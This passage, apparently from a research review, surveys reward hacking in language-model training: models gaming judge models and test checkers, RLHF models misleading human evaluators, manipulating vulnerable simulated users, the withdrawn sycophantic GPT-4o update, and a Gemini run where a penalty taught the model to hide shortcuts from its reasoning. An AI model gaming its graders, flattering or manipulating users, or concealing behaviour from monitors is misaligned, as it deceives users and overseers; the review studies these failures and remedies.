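The errors in these experiments were planted, but models also exploit unintended flaws. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based answer checker, either alone or with a small judge model that reviewed the answers the checker rejected. They also fine-tuned a judge. On difficult cases that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were correct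 from 68% to 73%.

The better test results did not carry over to training. After about 450 steps on one set of mathematics problems, the reward from the fine-tuned judge rose sharply while the reward from GPT-4o, a much larger model, began to fall. The model being trained had learned to give answers with almost no content or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted. The table shows the best score from each run.

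| Training problems | Rules alone | Rules plus general-verifier | Rules plus Huang and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On the science questions, the model trained with the exploited judge scored slightly below its untrained level of 36.4. These are the best scores, not the final ones, so they understate the damage.

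Fine-tuning a judge to check answers does not always create this problem. During training, the model did not exploit general-verifier, which was also fine-tuned for this purpose, or the original judge that Huang and colleagues had started from. Yet both judges accepted many deliberately empty or misleading answers in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model was not capable enough to exploit the original judge. They report one run for each combination, so chance may also have played a part.

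Chance clearly mattered in *AdvJudge-Zero*, by Li, Wu and Liu. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed on mathematics problems, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Most of the collapsed models settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. Reward-inaction learners lock on for a similar reason, since a few early false positives can determine what the learner does from then on.

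A stronger judge may not detect the exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used one judge as the standard of quality and trained other judges to imitate it. Models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict learned to write answers that misled the standard judge into scoring them highly. These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark graded by a judge model. Huang and colleagues could rely on GPT-4o more safely because it agreed closely with human annotators and the exploits they found were crude.

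Fixed rules can have loopholes too. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model must find a rule for which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the model's answer gave each listed train the correct direction, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains one by one.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with this checker and the other with a stricter checker that renamed the trains before testing the answer, so that a list of names would fail. For the copy trained with the looser checker, scores under both checkers rose together until about step 250. After that, its score under the looser checker kept rising while its score under the stricter one levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with the stricter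 checker showed almost no gap. Since only the checker differed, this is good evidence that the loophole caused the shortcut, at least in this one pair of runs.

The same shortcut appeared in models already in public use. GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, used it on 184 of 250 hard puzzles. GPT-5 mini used it on none at its lowest reasoning setting, 18 at the middle setting and 59 at the highest. The older GPT-4o never used it. However, these models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, and OpenAI has not published full details of how it trained them.

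### Which weaknesses a model finds

A weakness in the judge does harm only if the model finds it before training ends. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict whether it will by measuring how often the model writes a given kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 250 answers per step, 4% of them are meaningless text, and the judge accepts 10% of those. Training then rewards an average of one meaningless answer per step, or 300 over 300 steps. In the study's tests with a deliberately weakened judge, exploitation occurred at about that scale.

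A model can learn from earlier training how to trigger an evaluator's errors. In *Countdown-Code*, which Gupta and Joshi review, models could earn a reward by overwriting the program that tested their work. Two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and their true performance stalled. The researchers also trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the trick, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began to use it within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

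Another study in the survey planted eight biases in judges that graded answers against a rubric. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to exploit. A run that ends at step 100 may therefore look safe only because it ended before the model found the bias.

The evidence is also limited because the studies that Gupta and Joshi review rarely train models with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the models belong to the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. A more capable model might find more weaknesses in the evaluator, but it would also have less to gain from exploiting them because it can answer more questions correctly without a shortcut. These studies cannot show which effect would be larger.

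### Leaky tests that did little damage

Some evaluators accept many wrong answers without teaching the model to write more of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of training the same small coding model on 250 short programming problems. Five runs used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and five used about a hundred extra tests per problem. Each run lasted 400 steps, and the study fixed its main comparison and criteria in advance.

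The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. The study rules out a loss of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence. That is half the margin set in advance, but a loss of that size would still be substantial, because all the models gained only between 1.6 and 2.9 points on new problems.

The tests sometimes rewarded only bad programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, all the passing programs failed the extra tests. As noted earlier, though, only about half of such suspected false positives proved to be wrong code.

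The share of false positives nevertheless did not grow during training. The wrong programs were genuine attempts to solve the problems and had different bugs, so they had no shared trigger for the model to learn. On the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another. Untrained models made the same kinds of mistake, which suggests that the tests rewarded existing errors rather than causing new ones.

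In the keyword experiments, a single word worked on every sum, so whatever the model learned from one question helped it earn reward on the next. A bug that passes the tests for one problem, however, usually earns nothing on another.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key also gives the model no trick that works on every question, but it can do more damage because it penalises the correct answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang built wrong keys for 12,769 problems from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model they trained.

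With 10% of answer keys wrong, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with correct keys. With all of them wrong, accuracy was 9.8 points lower, and the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The model trained on entirely wrong keys was more likely than the untrained model to solve a problem on a single attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts. Training made its answers more uniform without extending the range of problems it could solve.

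J helps explain why these keys mislead the model. Suppose 30% of the model's wrong answers to a question match the wrong key. The checker then accepts 30% of wrong answers and no correct ones, so J is −0.3 for that question. Keys drawn from the model's own mistakes are especially harmful because they reward errors it already tends to make.

Training with keys chosen at random left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Accuracy should have barely changed, because random keys match very few of the model's answers and J should therefore be close to 0. A possible explanation, which J alone does not capture, is that the rare rewards went to guesses that happened to match a key, which would teach the model to guess instead of working out the answer.

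Real answer keys also contain such errors. In the sample of database-query problems mentioned earlier, 62% of the keys had them. Zhu and Kang corrected that sample and trained five models on each version. Models trained on the original keys were 5–12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected keys.

### Correct answers rejected in a pattern

Patterned false negatives usually do less harm, because a model can often learn to write its answers in a way the checker accepts. In the most extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so J was close to 0. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to add repeated words that confused the language detector. J then rose, and both models learned the arithmetic after a delay.

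A model's way of avoiding one error can also affect whether it triggers another. When Egashira and colleagues combined the ban on English with a reward for "Certainly", with the ban taking priority, Qwen3-1.7B suffered only a delay, because answering in Chinese made it unlikely to write the English word. OLMo3-7B collapsed completely under the same checker.

A checker that rejects correct answers in a pattern can still lower the score a model reaches in a training run of fixed length. In Huang and colleagues' science experiment, the rule-based checker rejected about half of the correct answers, and adding general-verifier raised the trained model's score by 3.6 points. If a checker rejects every answer to one kind of question, however the model writes it, the model gets no reward to learn from on those questions.

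## Models trained on human approval, in studies and in use

The models in the previous section often exploited their evaluators in ways a human reader would notice, such as by producing imitation code or empty answers. Errors are harder to notice when a model exploits weaknesses in human judgement, because the people checking the model share those weaknesses. Researchers have looked for this effect by training small models and paying people to judge the results. OpenAI encountered a related problem in ChatGPT in April 2025.

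### Convincing answers that are still wrong

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study with real evaluators. Critics later found serious bugs in its code, so its figures may be unreliable.

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the question-answering task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python solution to a difficult problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed every test, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

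Wen and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model for each of the two tasks, first to imitate human-written solutions and then through reinforcement learning with PPO. For question answering, one reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots, and another from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

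People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

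| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reanalyses the result, gives the change as −1.8 points for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

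In programming, approval and evaluator errors rose by almost the same amount. Since correctness hardly changed, nearly all of the additional approvals must have been for wrong programs. In the second question-answering experiment, errors rose much more than approval did, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from chance.

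### How training selects convincing mistakes

This can happen without any intention to mislead. A reward model that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones still scores some wrong answers higher than others, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more common.

Suppose evaluators accept 35% of a model's clumsy wrong answers and 70% of its polished wrong answers. If 80% of its wrong answers are clumsy and the rest are polished, evaluators accept 42% of them overall. If training reverses the proportions, they accept 63%. As in the keyword experiments, the increase comes entirely from the change in the model's policy.

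Wen and colleagues read the question-answering model's outputs and found that it invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and one answer began by defending choice A and ended by defending choice B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their faults were subtler. In one case the model made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

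Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. In one example, the program that fooled the evaluator passed 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, while the one from before training, which the evaluator recognized as wrong, passed 58.3%.

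Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so less careful checking does not explain the result. Error rates also rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each experiment, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. The method did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two simple tests.

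### Objections to the study

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The question-answering results therefore come from people who had to judge an argument without reading most of the text it was about. Even before reinforcement learning, these evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time. Wen and colleagues took their time limits from earlier studies and did not test how the results would change with more time or with more skilled evaluators.

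The programming experiment used a weak test suite as its reward instead of human approval. The suite was chosen to resemble the way people check programs. The results suggest that habits learned from such a suite can also fool people, but they can't show that a reward model trained on human judgements would have taught the same habits. The experiment had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

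The most serious objection concerns the training itself. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that the bugs made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw instead of doing the task. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims.

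As a check, Wen and colleagues had also rewarded models for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading answers, but it doesn't show that training with those rewards resembled what developers normally do. One failed replication does not refute the other two experiments, but it does make the figures in the table poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does to a model.

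Chandna and colleagues accept the broader claim that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object to this study as evidence for it.

### From a slight preference to a habit

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which does not rely on the same training runs, measures four forms of language that is indifferent to the truth: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading someone with literally true statements. After RLHF, the evaluator gave more than 80% of a model's responses the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. All four forms also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. On a political neutrality benchmark, weasel words rose by 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and the other two forms by about 4% each.

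These figures measure how often certain kinds of wording appear and don't show how many people were misled. Some empty rhetoric only wastes the reader's time. But the figures show ratings and misleading language rising together, on tasks quite different from those of Wen and colleagues.

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, is a simpler case because raters may prefer it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which a bias in preference data skews the reward and then changes the model's behaviour.

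The standard mathematics of RLHF shows how large such a change can be. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over a frank one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model gives the flattering answer a lead of only 0.2 points. If training includes a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of flattery by

e^(0.2/β).

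A model that flattered people 10% of the time before training would do so about 45% of the time after training with β at 0.1, and about 86% of the time with β at 0.05. Raters who were almost evenly divided can thus produce a model that flatters most of the time. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because the reward model has already estimated the raters' preference correctly.

### Training on feedback from users

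Developers can also train a model directly on its users' reactions, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. Users are numerous and give feedback for free, but a model can influence some of them more easily than others.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

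Even a small group of vulnerable users can matter because a model can adapt its behaviour to each user. Suppose every user approves of an honest reply 60% of the time, while a manipulative reply wins approval 90% of the time from the vulnerable 2% and 30% of the time from the rest.

| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulative with everyone | 31.2% |
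| Manipulative only with vulnerable users | 60.6% |

Averaged over all users, the feedback favours honesty, with a J of about 0.29, but among vulnerable users J is −0.3. If conversations contain enough clues for the model to tell which users are vulnerable, training rewards it for manipulating them and for being honest with everyone else. A developer who watched only the average would see approval rise by 0.6 points, and a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would expect to find one with a vulnerable user.

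The experiments show that a model can learn to single out a rare group of users without anyone instructing it to. Because the users were simulated, the experiments cannot show how many real people are this easy to influence, or how clearly their messages would reveal it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

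The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and newer data.

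Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it on its own. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

Changes that seem safe separately can fail together. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the rewards initially put a frank answer 0.3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.18 points after one change and by 0.06 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and training starts to favour it. A small shift in the weights of the reward signals can therefore reverse the ranking of two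 answers, even if the standard behind each signal stays the same.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly gave good results. Its automated evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, looked fine, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results with the old version's, people seemed to like the update. These tests track thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. They could miss sycophancy for much the same reason as the new reward signal, since both relied on whether users liked the answers.

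The warning came from expert testers on staff who try out each model by hand. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None specifically reported sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI went with favourable numbers from users over the vague impression of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

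OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see the problem from early use and user feedback, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to revise the feedback itself so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. Long-term satisfaction may be a better measure, but it is still a form of approval, and a user whom the model has misled may stay satisfied for a long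 time.

### A misdirected penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes a different kind of flawed reward. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before its answer. A model can avoid such a penalty if it stops taking shortcuts or if it stops mentioning them.

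According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

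If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the model only by reading its reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. It is weaker evidence about whether the penalty affected the shortcuts themselves, which might have increased without it too.

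The run was small and was not part of any production model, so it does not show that the mistake affected a system in public use. However, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon itself, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training. Google cites the faulty run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### What experiments and company reports can establish

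An experiment can identify a cause because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Wen and colleagues could compare models rewarded for seeming right with models rewarded for being right, and other researchers could inspect their code and find the bugs. But the study used small models on two tasks, with evaluators who were short of time.

OpenAI's accounts concern an unintended failure in a widely used product, so they show that ordinary training and testing can let such a problem through. They are much weaker evidence about its cause. The company changed several things at once and hedged its explanation with phrases such as "we believe" and "likely". It does not report training the same model without the thumbs-up signal and comparing the two, which it would have needed to do to measure the signal's effect. It also gives no figure for how much more sycophantic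 the model became.

Company reports cannot show how common these failures are either, because they cover only problems that a company noticed and chose to publish. People noticed the GPT-4o problem quickly because excessive flattery is easy to recognise. Confident wrong answers of the kind Wen and colleagues looked for might do just as well in an A/B test, and users who believed them would have no reason to complain.

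## Tests of remedies

Developers who know that an evaluator makes errors can adjust the training calculation, repair or replace the evaluator, or check some answers with a more reliable method. Researchers have usually tested each remedy against a single kind of error. Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies, of which only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

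### Correcting rewards for known error rates

When errors are random, the average observed reward equals the false-positive rate, *f*, plus J times the true reward. Rearranging this gives an estimate of the true reward from each verdict:

estimated true reward = (observed reward − *f*)/J.

The invented evaluator from the first section accepts 85% of good answers and 25% of bad ones, so *f* is 0.25 and J is 0.60. The reward is then (1 − 0.25)/0.6 = 1.25 for an accepted answer and (0 − 0.25)/0.6 ≈ −0.42 for a rejected one. The average reward is 0.85 × 1.25 − 0.15 × 0.42 ≈ 1 for good answers and 0.25 × 1.25 − 0.75 × 0.42 ≈ 0 for bad ones, matching the true rewards.

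A single estimate can still be far off, especially when J is small, because dividing a reward by J divides its variance by J². If an evaluator accepts 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, the corrected reward is 5.5 for an accepted answer and −4.5 for a rejected one, although the true reward is always 0 or 1. Estimating a good answer's reward to the same precision takes about 70 times as many verdicts from this evaluator as from the one with a J of 0.60.

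GRPO cancels the correction because subtracting the group's average reward removes *f* and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes *J*. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace that standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without the errors. Dr.GRPO skips the division, so the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. This restores the strength of the rewards relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but it does not change which answers in a group score above average.

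The table shows accuracy with Dr.GRPO on GSM8K, except for the last two rows, which cover a programming benchmark called APPS.

| Source of the errors | J | Model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flips | 0.50 | Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| Simulated flips | 0.10 | Qwen3-0.6B | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-based reward model | 0.46 | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-based reward model | 0.46 | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
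| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (programs) | 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B (programs) | 0.24 | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy rose in every row, but some of the gain may come from something other than correcting the errors. With light simulated errors, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0%, well above the 65.7% it reached with perfect verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularisation, which helps a model generalise. Some of the gain could also be due to chance. In a separate test with GRPO, they corrected the rewards but left the standard deviation unchanged. Their algebra implies that this should make no difference, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the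 other. If runs vary that much, gains of two or three points are uncertain.

The main drawback is having to measure the evaluator's error rates. To do this, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions (1,494 for GSM8K) and made wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones. By their bound, the resulting estimate of J is within about 0.11 of the true value with 95% confidence. The number of questions needed for a given relative precision grows as 1/J², so a worse evaluator takes more questions to calibrate. Altered answers may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

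Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a similar correction and another that needs only the false-negative rate. One rule that needs only this rate uses it as the weight for each accepted answer, and uses the rate minus 1 for each rejected answer. For the evaluator above, the weights are +0.15 and −0.85. The average weight is then 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0 for good answers and 0.25 × 0.15 − 0.75 × 0.85 = −0.6 for bad ones. Training therefore discourages bad answers and, on average, neither encourages nor discourages good ones.

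Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected correct answers in certain formats, rechecking about 10% of the rejections raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

These corrections do not repair wrong answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang replaced half the keys with the model's own wrong answers and tried several modified training methods, including the correction that needs only the false-negative rate. All performed about as well as plain GRPO and scored more than 3% lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct keys. Knowing the true error rate did not help, because the correction weights all accepted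 answers equally and so still favours wrong answers that match wrong keys.

Developers can also try to average out random errors by generating more answers to each question. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models with simulated errors on GSM8K. The errors still reduced accuracy even with substantially more compute.

### Correcting for flipped preferences

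A similar correction works for comparisons between two answers. As shown earlier, random flips at rate η change the better answer's chance of being the recorded winner from *P* to η + (1 − 2η)*P*. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, fit this whole expression to the labels, so that the reward model can learn *P* itself. For each pair, training minimises

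−log[(e^Δ + *a*)/(e^Δ + 1)], with *a* = η/(1 − η),

where Δ is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's. With η at 0, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

The correction matters most when the reward model's scores strongly contradict a label. If the model scores the labelled winner five points below the loser, the ordinary loss has a gradient of 0.99 towards the label, out of a maximum of 1. The corrected loss, set for 20% flips, has a gradient of 0.02. This protects the reward model from wrong labels, but it also means that a correct label has almost no effect when the model's scores are badly wrong.

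In one test, Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Qwen-3-1.7B wrote 20 summaries of each post, a reward model chose one, and GPT-5 compared it with Qwen's default summary. The chosen summary won 63.3% of the time when the reward model was trained with the ordinary loss and 71.6% with the corrected one. Without added flips, the rates were 81.3% and 81.5%, so the correction recovered a little under half of the drop in win rate. The test covered only the reward model's choices and did not include training a language model against its scores.

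Developers rarely know how many labels are wrong, so Wang and colleagues treat η as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm, provided that an error-free judge would always prefer the same answer. But preferences are often less clear-cut. If people choose one answer 60% of the time even without labeling errors, a loss that assumes 40% of labels are flipped treats that preference as certain.

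Many developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares models trained with some labels flipped against a baseline trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO's win rate against the baseline fell from 45.9% to 34.5%. The reliability-weighted version's win rate was 53.4% at 10% flips and 55.1% at 30%. Because it beat a baseline trained without added flips, undoing those flips cannot explain all of its gain over ordinary DPO.

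Those methods assume or simulate flips at a fixed rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flip depend on the pair and estimates that chance during training. With simulated flips of this kind, the estimates clearly separated flipped pairs from the rest, and performance stayed consistent as flips became more common. Because the flips were simulated, the test does not show whether the method would detect a bias that real raters share.

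### Estimating the reliability of each rater

When several raters label the same items, a developer can estimate how much to trust each one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene described a method for estimating the correct labels and the raters' error rates together. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and measures how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recalculates how likely each label is to be correct, giving more weight to reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

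Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, while two raters who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, or an 80% chance, although a simple vote would choose B. The full method uses a table for each rater showing how likely that rater is to give each verdict for each true label, so it can also allow for someone who calls too many ties.

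In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to MultiPref, which contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. Their version, reliability-guided preference optimisation, also gives a pair less weight when reliable raters disagree. It classed 29.0% of pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% under a simple vote, and left the ties out of training.

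On Arena-Hard, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. In tests with the Llama model, most of the benefit disappeared without the reliability estimates. Some raters had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. Another dataset did not identify its raters, so the researchers used each verdict's position in the list instead.

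Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, need only one label per pair, because they use the model under training as a second opinion. If a rater's estimated reliability is *q*, and the model gives the labelled winner a probability *p* of being better, the label is correct with probability

*w* = *pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)).

With *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5, *w* is 0.9. If *p* falls to 0.05, *w* falls to 0.32, and the label has less than a third of its ordinary influence on the model. The rater's reliability then moves towards the average *w* of their labels.

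On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark graded by a judge model, RE-PO raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% and Llama-3-8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%. The training data did not identify individual raters, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one rater's. With the MultiPref data, which has 227 raters, RE-PO beat DPO by 3.0 and 4.4 points. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations of model and training method in the main test.

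RE-PO depends on the model's own probabilities being roughly accurate. Cao and colleagues prove that it recovers a rater's true reliability if those probabilities are already accurate, and warn that with a badly misaligned model it could treat wrong labels as reliable.

### Why correlated raters weaken voting

Three independent raters who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct verdict by majority vote 78.4% of the time. If two of them always agree, they decide every vote, and the majority is right only 70% of the time.

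A reliability model can make this worse because it assumes that raters' errors are independent, and so treats constant agreement as a sign of accuracy. The three raters in this example are equally accurate, but the model would rate the two who always agree as perfect and the third as right only 58% of the time, which is how often that rater agrees with them.

Some methods try to model the shared causes of judges' errors. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and resisted two stock phrases that fool individual judges. Kohli studied nine judges whose combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes. The methods for combining those verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study trained a model on the combined verdicts.

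### Second opinions on rejected answers

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a developer can send only the rejections to another evaluator. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which rechecks rejected answers with a judge model of 1.5 billion parameters. It improved the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. A similar combination of rules and a judge model improved the score by 2.3 points and added 25.7% to training time.

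A second opinion on rejected answers cannot correct the first checker's false positives, and it can add new ones. The combination rejects a good answer only when both evaluators do, but accepts a bad one when either does. Of the mathematics checkers in the audits section, the rule-based one rejects 10.4% of good answers and accepts no bad ones, while the judge model rejects 16.2% of good answers and accepts 33.6% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, together they reject only 1.7% of good answers but accept 33.6% of bad ones, so J falls from 0.90 to 0.65. The judge would raise J only if it accepted fewer than about 9% of bad answers. TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

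### Hardened judges

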